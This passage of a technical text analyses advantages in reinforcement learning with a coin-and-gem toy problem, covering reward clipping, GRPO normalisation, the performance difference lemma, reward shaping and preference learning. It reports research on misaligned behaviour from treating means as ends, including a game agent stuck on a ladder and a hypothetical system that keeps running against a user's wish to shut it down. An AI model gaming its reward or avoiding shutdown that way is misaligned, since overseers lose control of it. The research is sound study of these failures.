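A milder version of clipping changes only rewards outside the interval from −1 to 1, replacing each with the nearer endpoint. Its effect depends on the unit of reward. If the coin is worth 1 and the gem 5, clipping makes them equal. If the designer first divides both rewards by 5, they become 0.2 and 1, and clipping changes nothing. Two designers whose rewards differ only in their unit can therefore train agents that behave differently.

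Clipping after shaping can do even more damage. In the shaped example, only walking has a positive reward, so clipping turns that reward into 1 and all the others into −1. The agent still walks to the corridor, but once there it is indifferent between the gem and nothing. At the hub, the gap between the coin and leaving is zero, so the gap ratio is undefined.

Logarithmic squashing compresses large rewards without making them all equal. A common form replaces a positive reward x with ln(1 + x) and treats negative rewards symmetrically. The coin then gives 0.69 and the gem 1.79, which makes walking worth 1.61 and the gap ratio 2.33. If the designer had written the rewards as 100 and 500, the ratio after squashing would be 1.21. Gao discusses a similar result by Chen and Roth (2024) about studies that use ln(1 + Y) to measure the effect of a treatment on an outcome Y. If the treatment moves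 anyone to or from zero, changing the units of Y can make the average effect arbitrarily large or small.

Some designers squash only the numbers the critic learns to predict, not the rewards. Reversing the squashing before subtracting then recovers the right gaps if outcomes are certain, but may not if they are uncertain. Suppose walking reaches the corridor only half the time and otherwise ends the episode, so the value of walking is 2.25. A critic that averages squashed returns learns (ln 5.5 + 0)/2 = 0.85, and reversing the squashing gives 1.35.

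### Running normalisation

Another way to handle rewards of very different sizes is to normalise using a running estimate of their average and spread. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced one such method, Pop-Art, partly to make clipping unnecessary. It normalises the values the critic learns to predict. An agent using Pop-Art did at least as well as one with clipped rewards on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median difference in its favour was 0.4 percent, but the mean was 34 percent.

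At any one moment, this kind of normalisation subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same number, so gap ratios stay the same. As with a changing potential, the ratios can be wrong if a critic's estimates for two actions date from different times. If the divisor rose from 1 to 2 between the updates for the coin and for walking, the critic would store 1 and 2.25, and the gap ratio would appear to be 2.25. Pop-Art avoids this by adjusting the critic's last layer whenever the normalisation changes, so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Methods that divide the rewards themselves don't make this correction, so their critics' estimates are off until further training adjusts them to the new scale.

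In an episodic task, subtracting a running average from each reward, rather than from each value, changes the gaps, as a step penalty does.

Many algorithms also normalise advantages before using them to update the policy, subtracting the average advantage in a batch of experience and dividing by the standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that these statistics depend on the batch and can be noisy when it is small. Normalising leaves the ratios of gaps within a batch unchanged, but it puts advantages from different batches in different units.

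### A separate unit for every prompt

The training of language models often takes this further and uses a different divisor for each prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives a reward. The prompt plays the role of the state and a whole response that of a single action. The group's average reward serves as the estimate of the state value, so the method needs no critic. The advantage of a response is

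Â = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Within one prompt, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the ratios of gaps unchanged. Suppose a group at the hub contains one run of each kind, with returns of 4.5, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives 2.67, −0.83 and −1.83, the same advantages as for the agent that picks at random. Dividing by the standard deviation of 1.93 gives 1.38, −0.43 and −0.95, and the gap ratio is still 4.5.

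Between prompts, it is not. Take one prompt on which a good response earns a coin, worth 1, and another on which a good response earns a gem, worth 5. Bad responses earn nothing. The model gives four responses to each prompt, two of them good:

| | Coin prompt | Gem prompt | Gem gap / coin gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Mean subtracted | −0.5 and 0.5 | −2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
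| Divided by each prompt's own standard deviation (0.5 and 2.5) | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 1 |
| Divided by one standard deviation for both (1.80) | −0.28 and 0.28 | −1.39 and 1.39 | 5 |

The third row treats a coin and a gem as equally important. The fourth, which uses a single divisor, preserves the ratio.

The distortion also occurs when every prompt has the same possible rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that GRPO gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because the rewards in those groups vary least. It proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact size of the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation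 is √(k(G − k))/G. With four correct out of eight, it is 0.5, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer becomes 2. With one correct out of eight, it is 0.33, and the gap becomes 3.02. If all eight get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the group gives no training signal.

For large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, a result Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 then counts about 3.2 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, although both add the same expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards does not change which response to a given prompt is best, since all responses to that prompt share the divisor. But the same weights serve every prompt, so the divisor matters when an update that helps with one prompt hurts on another.

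Partial credit makes the problem worse. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained a search agent on scores from another language model, which could give partial marks and did not always score the same answer consistently. In a group of 16, a lone success received an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by 0.1, so a small grading error could count as much as a solved problem. In a comparison of two runs that differed only in whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, the run without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation. Its scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the other run. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement without the division when rewards allowed partial credit.

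Practice now varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean. For models that make decisions from images, *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) divides by one running estimate for all questions, but its results differed from GRPO's by no more than the variation between random seeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference in 80-step runs with a billion-parameter model. These results concern performance, and even where it is the same, the recorded advantages are in different units.

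One recent method changes ratios within a prompt as well. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, study models trained on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for correct formatting. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so in a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2. Removing the division by the standard deviation makes these advantages differ, but in their experiments on using software tools, models trained that way failed to learn the format. GDPO therefore normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

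Normalising each kind of reward separately gives it its own unit for each prompt. Suppose that of four responses, one is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and one is neither correct nor well formatted. With one point for each quality, the correct response and the well-formatted ones each score 1 more than the last response, so the ratio of the correctness gap to the format gap is 1. The standard deviations are 0.43 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so separate normalisation raises the ratio to 1.15. If three of the four had been both correct and well formatted and the fourth neither, the standard deviations would have been equal and the ratio would have stayed at 1.

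An observer with training logs can undo GRPO's division by multiplying each advantage by its group's standard deviation, if the developers recorded it. If they normalised each reward separately before adding them up, the observer needs the original scores for each reward, because the sum doesn't show how much each one contributed.

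## Which future behaviour an advantage assumes

The gap ratio of 4.5 at the hub depends on what the agent does once it reaches the corridor, though not on the potential or the unit of reward. An advantage measures how much expected return changes when the agent departs from a policy for a single action, and that change depends on the continuation policy, meaning the behaviour that follows the first action.

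Suppose the agent takes the gem only half the time when it reaches G, and otherwise leaves. The corridor is then worth 2.5 instead of 5, and walking is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 instead of 4.5. Taking the coin and leaving the hub both end the episode, so they are still worth 1 and 0. With the potentials of 2 and 10 used before:

| How often the agent takes the gem at G | Q(H, walk) | Shaped Q(H, walk) | Walk − coin | (walk − leave) / (coin − leave) |
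|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Half the time | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| One time in five | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Never | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The last two columns are the same with and without shaping because the proof of invariance holds for any policy, so invariance gives no reason to prefer one row to another. The ratio shows what walking is worth to the agent, which is 4.5 if it will act optimally in the corridor and 2.25 if it will waste half its visits there. The gem's reward is 5 in every row, so the second agent's lower ratio reflects its unreliability and doesn't mean that it cares half as much about the gem.

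The way a critic learns determines which row it approximates. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, so its estimate for walking approaches 4.5 even if the agent often leaves the corridor empty-handed while exploring. If a critic instead averages over the agent's actual choices, its estimate approaches 2.25.

The choice of future behaviour matters in practice when developers score the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat each step of a solution to a maths problem as an action. A step's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of a correct final answer. That probability depends on the model that finishes the solution, which they call the prover. A very strong prover can recover from a bad step as easily as it can build on a good one, so both steps have an advantage of about zero.

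A stronger prover can be made by letting the original model try K times and keeping the best answer. If the model succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. A step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.2 has an advantage of 0.10 for the model alone, 0.25 for the best of 4 attempts and 0.03 for the best of 32. When Setlur and colleagues used such advantages to guide a small model's search for solutions, the best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, benefited more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from serving as its own prover. The reward for a correct answer was always the same, so these differences come entirely from the continuation policy.

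A third kind of continuation appears in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026). Developers often train language models with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. At the optimum, an action's advantage equals the penalty weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that action to the reference model's. This advantage assumes that the agent continues with the policy that is optimal under the penalty and incurs the penalty on later actions too. With a penalty weight of 1 and a reference policy that picks actions at random, the trained agent in the example would take the gem 99 percent of the time. But the corridor would be worth only 4.31 after the penalty, so the gap ratio at the hub would be 3.88.

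### The performance difference lemma

An agent that changes its policy usually departs from the old one more than once. The performance difference lemma gives the total effect. It appears in Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For an old policy π, a new policy π′ and a starting state s₀,

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[A^π(s₀,a₀) + γA^π(s₁,a₁) + γ²A^π(s₂,a₂) + … | follow π′]

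The advantages are those of the old policy, but the states and actions are those of the new one. The proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, A^π(s,a) is the expected value of r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state.
2. Add these terms along a run of π′, discounting each step. The rewards add up to the return of π′. The values telescope, as the bonuses do in potential-based shaping, with V^π as the potential.
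3. Only −V^π(s₀) is left, so the expected sum is V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀).

*A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) proves a more general version of the lemma, in which any function of the state can replace V^π on both sides of the equation.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the lemma by switching policies one decision at a time. If the agent follows π′ for one step and then goes back to π, the change in return is the first advantage. The rest of the difference between the two policies comes from the next state onwards, discounted once, and the same argument applies there. The lemma thus expresses the effect of switching permanently to π′ as a discounted sum of advantages, each for a single-step switch.

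Many papers write the sum as an average over the states that π′ visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is the total weight 1 + γ + γ² + …. Kakade and Langford also multiply all values by 1 − γ, so when γ is 0.9, their advantages are a tenth the size of those used here.

The coin-and-gem problem is small enough to check the lemma directly, using two different old policies. One is optimal, and the other walks to the corridor but takes the gem only half the time, so its return is 2.25.

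| New policy | Return | Sum of advantages against the optimal policy | Sum of advantages against the half-the-time policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, take the gem | 4.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 |
| Take the coin | 1 | −3.5 | −1.25 |
| Walk, then leave | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 | 0 + 0.9 × (−2.5) = −2.25 |

Each sum is the new policy's return minus the old policy's. The coin's advantage depends on the continuation policy, but the difference between the coin and the gem as complete plans does not, so it is 3.5 in both columns.

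The lemma also explains why an agent can improve by acting on its own advantages. If it picks an action with the highest advantage in every state, no term in the sum is negative, so its return cannot fall. The old advantages are then out of date. When the half-the-time agent learns to take the gem every time, the coin's advantage drops from −1.25 to −3.5. This limit also applies to the method in *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which learns features of an environment without any reward and later computes advantages for whatever reward a user specifies. Those advantages are still relative to the policy used to learn the features, and the guarantee for reusing them covers only small policy changes.

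Small advantages along an agent's usual route do not show that its policy is nearly optimal, because the states that count are the ones the new policy visits. Suppose an agent takes the coin at H and would leave if it were at G. Its state values are 1 at H and 0 at G, so walking from H to G has an advantage of −1 and looks like a mistake. Taking the gem at G has an advantage of 5, but the agent never reaches G. Changing both decisions gains −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, although changing only the first would lose 1.

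Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". They bound the agent's distance from the optimum by the average advantage still available on its own route, multiplied by a factor. This factor grows with how much more often an optimal policy visits some state than the agent does. It is infinite for the agent that never reaches the corridor, which makes the bound useless. They propose starting training runs from a wide range of states, so that the agent learns about places it would rarely reach by itself.

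### Regret and the ranking of policies

Regret is the return an agent loses by following its policy instead of an optimal one, V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀). By the lemma, it is the negative of the expected discounted sum of the optimal advantages of the agent's actions. The regret is 3.5 for taking the coin and 4.5 for walking and then leaving.

The same sum works for an agent that is still learning. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) shows that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, any learning algorithm's expected total regret is the sum of each action's gap to the best action times the expected number of times the agent takes it. With discounting, each gap is also multiplied by the discount factor for the step at which the agent takes the action. If the agent plays the coin-and-gem problem 100 times, takes the coin in 20 episodes,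 walks but leaves in 10, and gets the gem in the other 70, its total regret is 20 × 3.5 + 10 × 4.5 = 115.

When an action gap is small, each mistake loses little reward, but mistakes are also hard to detect. The regret bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for a standard version of Q-learning therefore contains terms proportional to one over each gap. While learning, an agent can lose a lot of reward in total on a choice that has only a tiny gap in the critic's table.

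In a fixed MDP, advantages are enough to calculate regret and to rank policies that start from the same state. They are also enough when the starting state is random, provided every policy has the same starting distribution, because shaping then changes every policy's return by the same constant, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out. If the environment also changes, the comparison needs further terms for the differences in rewards and transitions. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) works out these terms.

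Ranking behaviours by return requires the discounted sum of their advantages, because an average per step can give the wrong order. Walking and then leaving falls 4.5 short of the optimal policy's return over two steps, an average of 2.25 per step, while taking the coin falls 3.5 short in one step. The average therefore ranks walking and leaving, which returns 0, above taking the coin, which returns 1. Oh and colleagues, who score the runs of language-model agents, consider both sums and averages and choose whichever works best for each task. That may be sensible for picking out successful runs, since a sum can favour long ones, but an averaged score does not measure a difference in return.

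### When the change lasts

A single gap can mislead about a lasting change, and Denis (2019) criticizes the action gap for this reason in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. The difficulty does not arise in the original coin-and-gem problem because the agent never returns to the hub. Suppose it could also wait there for one step, with no reward. Waiting once and then walking is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, only 0.45 less than walking immediately. Taking the coin loses 3.5, so on one-step gaps it looks nearly eight times as bad as waiting. But an agent that always waits gets nothing and loses 4.5, which is more than it would lose by taking the coin.

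The cake example of Bellemare and colleagues has the same structure. Eating once lowers the expected return by ε, and eating at every opportunity lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε when γ is 0.9.

Denis instead proposes the policy gap, which is the smallest difference in value, at a given state, between a policy and any other policy that chooses differently there. (*Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* uses "policy gap" to mean a policy's regret.) When the agent can wait, the optimal policy's action gap at the hub, in the narrow sense, is 0.45, but its policy gap is 3.5, because the best policy that never walks from the hub takes the coin. When the agent can't wait, both gaps are 3.5.

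Denis wanted to explain why agents fail to learn the best long-run policy. In one set of experiments, an agent could settle for a small reward nearby or travel to a large one. When the discount factor was barely high enough to make travelling optimal, the average policy gap was about 0.0005, and all five runs settled for the small reward, even though the algorithm had a guarantee of near-optimal performance. With a slightly higher discount factor, the gap was about 0.0025, and all five runs learned to travel, despite a looser error tolerance.

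The objection is right about single gaps, but it does not show that advantages lack the necessary information. The lemma gives the loss from always waiting as 0.45 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5. The cake formula follows similarly, with γ/2 in place of 0.9 because the agent has only a 50 percent chance of facing the choice again. The lemma also covers temporary changes: waiting three times and then walking loses 0.45 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.22. The policy gap cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only the loss from the nearest alternative. At the hub that alternative is the coin, so the gap of 3.5 does not measure the loss from waiting.

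The sum requires more information than one gap. An observer needs the advantages in every state the new policy would visit, including those of actions the agent rarely takes, which a trained critic may estimate inaccurately. The observer also needs to know how often the new policy would reach each state, which depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

Some critics' action values already include part of the effect of a lasting change in behaviour. To widen the action gaps, Bellemare and colleagues altered the learning rule to treat any action that leaves the agent in the same state as one the agent will repeat. This would lower the value of waiting from 4.05 to 0 and leave the values of walking and taking the coin unchanged. Waiting would then fall short of the best action by 1.29 times as much as taking the coin does, instead of 0.13 times, although the rewards and the optimal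 policy would be the same for both critics.

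## What advantages leave out about states, rewards and goals

Advantages compare actions available in the same state, and sums of advantages compare policies that start from the same state. People who study an agent often also want to say that it prefers one situation to another, or that it wants something for its own sake. Shaping can reverse such claims without changing any advantage, so an observer who has only the advantages cannot know whether the claims are true.

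### Comparing two states

The earlier potentials of 2 and 10 reverse the order of the hub's and the corridor's values without changing the agent's behaviour, so we can't tell from state values whether the agent values G above H. In general, shaping changes the difference V*(G) − V*(H) by Φ(H) − Φ(G). Since a designer can choose the two potentials separately, the difference can take any value.

The question has an answer if the agent can choose between the two states. Suppose again that the agent can wait at the hub, H, for one step with no reward. From H, walking leads to G and waiting leads back to H, so the gap between these actions compares being at G next with being at H next.

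| | Immediate reward | Discounted later value | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: walk | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Original: wait | 0 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shaped: walk | 7 | −4.5 | 2.5 |
| Shaped: wait | −0.2 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| Difference | 7.2 | −6.75 | 0.45 |

The agent prefers the corridor by 0.45 with either reward. This gap is the original difference in state values, discounted by one step. But how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from later value depends on the potential. With the original reward, the whole gap comes from later value. With the shaped reward, walking has the higher immediate reward and the lower later value.

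The same method works for any two states if some earlier state offers one action leading to each. The gap then compares reaching one state with reaching the other, including any reward for the moves themselves. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a similar cancellation for human judgements. When two stretches of behaviour begin in the same state, the value of that state cancels out of the comparison.

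The earlier state has to be part of the environment the agent trained in. Suppose an observer invents one after training, with two doors that give no reward and lead to G and H. The doors are worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 under the original critic, but −4.5 and 2.25 under the shaped critic. To correct the shaped values, the observer would have to add the shaping bonus for each door, which requires knowing the potential.

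### Ends and means

The claim that the agent gets a reward for entering the corridor is false in the original problem, where walking gives 0, and true in the shaped one, where it gives 7. A different potential makes the contrast sharper. With a potential of 0 at the hub and 5 at the corridor, the rewards are:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the corridor | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
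| Take the coin | 1 | 1 | −3.5 |
| Leave the hub | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Take the gem | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the corridor | 0 | −5 | −5 |

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Going by the original rewards, the gem is the final goal and the corridor is a means to it. Going by the shaped rewards, reaching the corridor is itself rewarding, and the agent takes the gem only to avoid a penalty. The advantages are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which description is right.

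Two perfectly trained agents with these rewards would also behave the same in a new environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same and every move keeps its full shaped reward. If someone removed the gem, for example, walking would return 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 with the shaped reward, the same as with the original, and both agents would take the coin. Their behavior can differ when someone keeps only part of the shaped reward. If a designer concluded that the agent should like corridors, and so kept the 4.5 for arriving but not the penalty for leaving, the agent would walk to an empty corridor.

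Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study mistakes of this kind. They imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Their formal example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε and leads to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. There the agent can stay, or continue to a goal state that gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. If a faulty reward function assigns 5 to the instrumental state, a twentieth of the reward for the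 goal, staying there earns 5 per step under that function, while moving on earns only 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of a state's value into its reward, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. The danger arises when the agent can seldom return to the goal but can easily remain in a state that is valuable only as a step towards it. They point to an agent trained on a learned reward function in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. They also describe a hypothetical system whose user wants it to shut down. If the system gets a reward for each step towards shutting down, it may keep running to repeat those steps.

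The coin-and-gem problem has the same weakness once the agent can wait. Suppose a designer replaces the original reward with the optimal value of the state the agent enters. Walking then gives 5, once. Waiting gives 4.5 every time, which is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 in total, so the agent never leaves the hub. If the designer uses optimal advantages instead, walking gives 0 and waiting gives −0.45, so the agent walks. An advantage includes the value of the state the agent enters but subtracts the value of the state it leaves, so the agent cannot gain by repeatedly entering a valuable state.

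### Using advantages as rewards

Optimal advantages work as a reward in a fixed environment because shaping with the potential V* produces them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove a similar result for the advantages of any policy. If a designer replaces the reward with the advantages of a policy π, every policy's return from a state s falls by V^π(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The result also follows from the performance difference lemma.

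For a policy that is not optimal, however, using its advantages as a reward differs from picking the action with the highest advantage. For the earlier agent, which takes the coin and would leave the corridor empty-handed, the advantage is −1 for walking, 0 for taking the coin and 5 for taking the gem. An agent that picks the highest advantage at the hub takes the coin, but one that maximises the discounted sum of these advantages walks to the gem.

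Some developers may have used advantages as rewards without realising it. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. A program then fits a number to each step so that the segment with the higher total is usually the one people chose. This method assumes that people judge a segment by its partial return, the reward collected within it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) draws on the group's earlier finding that regret explained human choices better. A segment's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed.

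The two assumptions predict different answers when a person compares one step of walking with one step of taking the coin. By partial return, the coin is better, 1 to 0, and the usual logistic model of noisy choice predicts that the person picks it 73 percent of the time. By regret, walking is better by 3.5, and the same model predicts that the person picks it 97 percent of the time. If people judge by regret, a program that assumes partial return will learn optimal advantages but treat them as rewards.

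Mistaking exact advantages for rewards is mostly harmless because the best policies stay the same. It does waste effort, since an agent could simply take the action with the highest advantage in each state. The mistake is riskier with learned advantages. When the two segments in a pair have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every learned advantage leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the data do not determine the constant. The highest exact optimal advantage in every state is zero, but the highest learned advantage may not be.

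In the version of the problem with waiting, suppose the program learns numbers that are all too high by 1. If another agent is trained with these numbers as rewards, walking and then taking the gem gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Waiting gives −0.45 + 1 = 0.55 per step, for a discounted total of 5.5, so the agent waits forever. If the numbers are all too low by 5, walking and taking the gem gives −9.5 and taking the coin gives −8.5, so the agent takes the coin to end the episode early. An agent that simply picks the action with the highest number in each state walks in both cases.

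Knox and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, generated at random, with simulated preferences based on regret. They compared agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage with agents that used the learned advantages as a reward. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference matched a prediction based on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. The prediction was that an agent using advantages as a reward would never end the episode if some loop had a positive total advantage, and would always end it if every loop had a negative total. This behavior improved performance when it suited the task and reduced it when it did not.

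One remedy is to subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers there. This removed every difference between the two kinds of agent in 90 gridworlds, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the best policy if people had in fact judged by partial return. They prefer to extend the segments past the end of the episode. Steps after the end count as zero, so the constant no longer cancels when one segment has more of these steps than the other. This moved the highest number in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Without these extra steps, agents that used the learned numbers as a reward performed poorly.

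In 100 gridworlds, Q-learning learned faster with the learned advantages as its reward than with the true reward, as one would expect from a reward shaped with a good potential.

Knox and colleagues also reinterpreted how developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems. The developers learned a reward function from human comparisons and then trained the model as if each reply were the whole task, although a conversation can have many turns. If the learned numbers are rewards, this training ignores a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. If they are advantages, they already include that effect, and the model should give the reply with the highest number.

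The form of the reward model also matters. Marklund and colleagues consider people who take the future into account when choosing between single steps from the same state, and a program that wrongly assumes they judge by partial return. The program learns state values, up to a constant, as its reward, and the resulting agent gets stuck in the instrumental state. If the outcome of each action is certain, people who judge by regret would make the same choices. Knox and colleagues' program learns a different reward because it assigns rewards to actions in states. Marklund and colleagues' program assigns them only to states, so it cannot subtract the value of the state the agent leaves.

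### When the environment changes

Suppose someone damages the path to the corridor, so that walking reaches G only one time in ten and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Walking is now worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45, and the agent should take the coin. What it does depends on how the designer stored the reward:

| Reward in the new environment | Walk | Coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.45 | 1 | coin |
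| Old advantages, one number per action | 0 | −3.5 | walk |
| Original reward shaped with the old V* | −4.05 | −3.5 | coin |

The old advantage of walking is 0 because walking used to always lead to the corridor. If this advantage is stored as the reward for walking, it stays at 0 even when the agent never reaches the corridor. The shaped reward depends on where the agent ends up. If the agent reaches the corridor, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0, and if it fails, it gets 0 + 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. The average is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−4.5) = −4.05, which is 0.55 less than the coin, the same gap as with the original reward. The two ways of storing the reward were equivalent in the old environment.

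*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) identified this problem in methods that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. The paper calls the advantage a valid reward but a "heavily entangled" one, because the advantage depends on what was optimal in the training environment. In some of the paper's experiments, this kind of reward led the agent to copy the expert's old behaviour after the environment changed.

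The shaped reward in the table gives the right choice, but an observer cannot reconstruct it from the advantages alone, because it depends on the original reward for failing to reach the corridor, which is 0. Walking never failed in the old environment, so that reward had no effect on any advantage there. If it were 1, walking would now be worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35, and the agent should walk.

This problem underlies Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, which shows that once an action's transition probabilities change, redistribution can set its expected reward in the new environment to any target while leaving the old advantages the same. To prove this, they write two linear equations for each such action. One keeps its expected reward the same in the old environment, and the other sets it to the target in the new one. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each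 other, so the equations always have a common solution. In the example, the expected immediate reward for walking in the new environment is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9y, where y is the reward for failing, so setting y to the target divided by 0.9 gives the target.

The theorem applies to advantages and to anything else computable from action values, including the agent's optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. Advantages from the damaged path would help here because they depend on the reward for failing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from an agent that is still learning, and mentions rewards that remain useful in a different environment only as a possible alternative aim.

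Stronger assumptions about the reward can also help. Assuming that it depends only on the current state and action rules out redistribution, but the table of old advantages is itself such a reward, and it fails. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, and that leaving the hub and leaving the corridor lead to the same state of having nothing, which gives 0. Then the gem gives 5, because that is the gap at the corridor, and the coin gives 1, because that is the gap between taking the coin and leaving. Walking is worth 4.5 more than leaving the hub, which is exactly the discounted value of the gem (0.9 × 5), so entering the corridor gives 0 and is only a means to the gem. Both shaped rewards violate these assumptions, because they give different amounts for leaving the hub and leaving the corridor.

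Fu and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that also get a reward for random behaviour. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the current state, and the environment meets a condition on how its states are connected, then a learned reward that gives the right policy in one environment gives the right policy in all of them. Their method learns a reward for each state and a separate shaping term, which absorbs the state values. In their tests, the learned reward still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after the environment changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed. But the gaps in the coin-and-gem problem cannot confirm that the reward depends only on the current state, because there are three gaps and three unknown rewards, so some set of rewards would fit any gaps.

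### When people are wrong about the environment

The same failure can occur in a fixed environment if the people who compare segments misunderstand the environment. Suppose the path works one time in ten, but a person thinks it always works. Judging by regret, this person prefers segments in which the agent walks toward the coin. An agent that learns the person's advantages and uses them as a reward will walk, and will usually get nothing.

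Knowing the path correctly does not help the agent if it assumes that the person knows it too. The person's choices imply that walking is worth 4.5, but the agent calculates that the gem accounts for only 0.45 of this. The agent can explain the rest by supposing that the person places a reward of 4.05 on walking itself, but it would then be mistaking the person's false belief about the path for a final goal.

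To avoid this, Marklund and Van Roy propose a different model of human choice, in which people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return. This is the reward within the segment plus the person's own estimate of the value of its last state. A program fits both the rewards and these estimates to the person's choices. The agent then keeps the rewards, discards the estimates and plans with its own knowledge of the environment. In the example, it would learn that the coin gives 1 and the gem 5, and would take the coin.

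They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often made different choices. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the person's estimate of that state's value then cancelled out.

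The method can detect shaping only because it also compares segments that start in different states. Without discounting, the case Marklund and Van Roy treat, shaping the reward with a potential Φ and lowering the value estimates by Φ lowers a segment's score by the value of Φ at its first state. If both segments start in the same state, the change cancels and the choices are consistent with either reward. The method therefore relies on people to supply comparisons between states, which an agent's advantages do not contain. It also relies on people judging as the model assumes. If they have false beliefs and judge by regret, it learns the wrong reward too.

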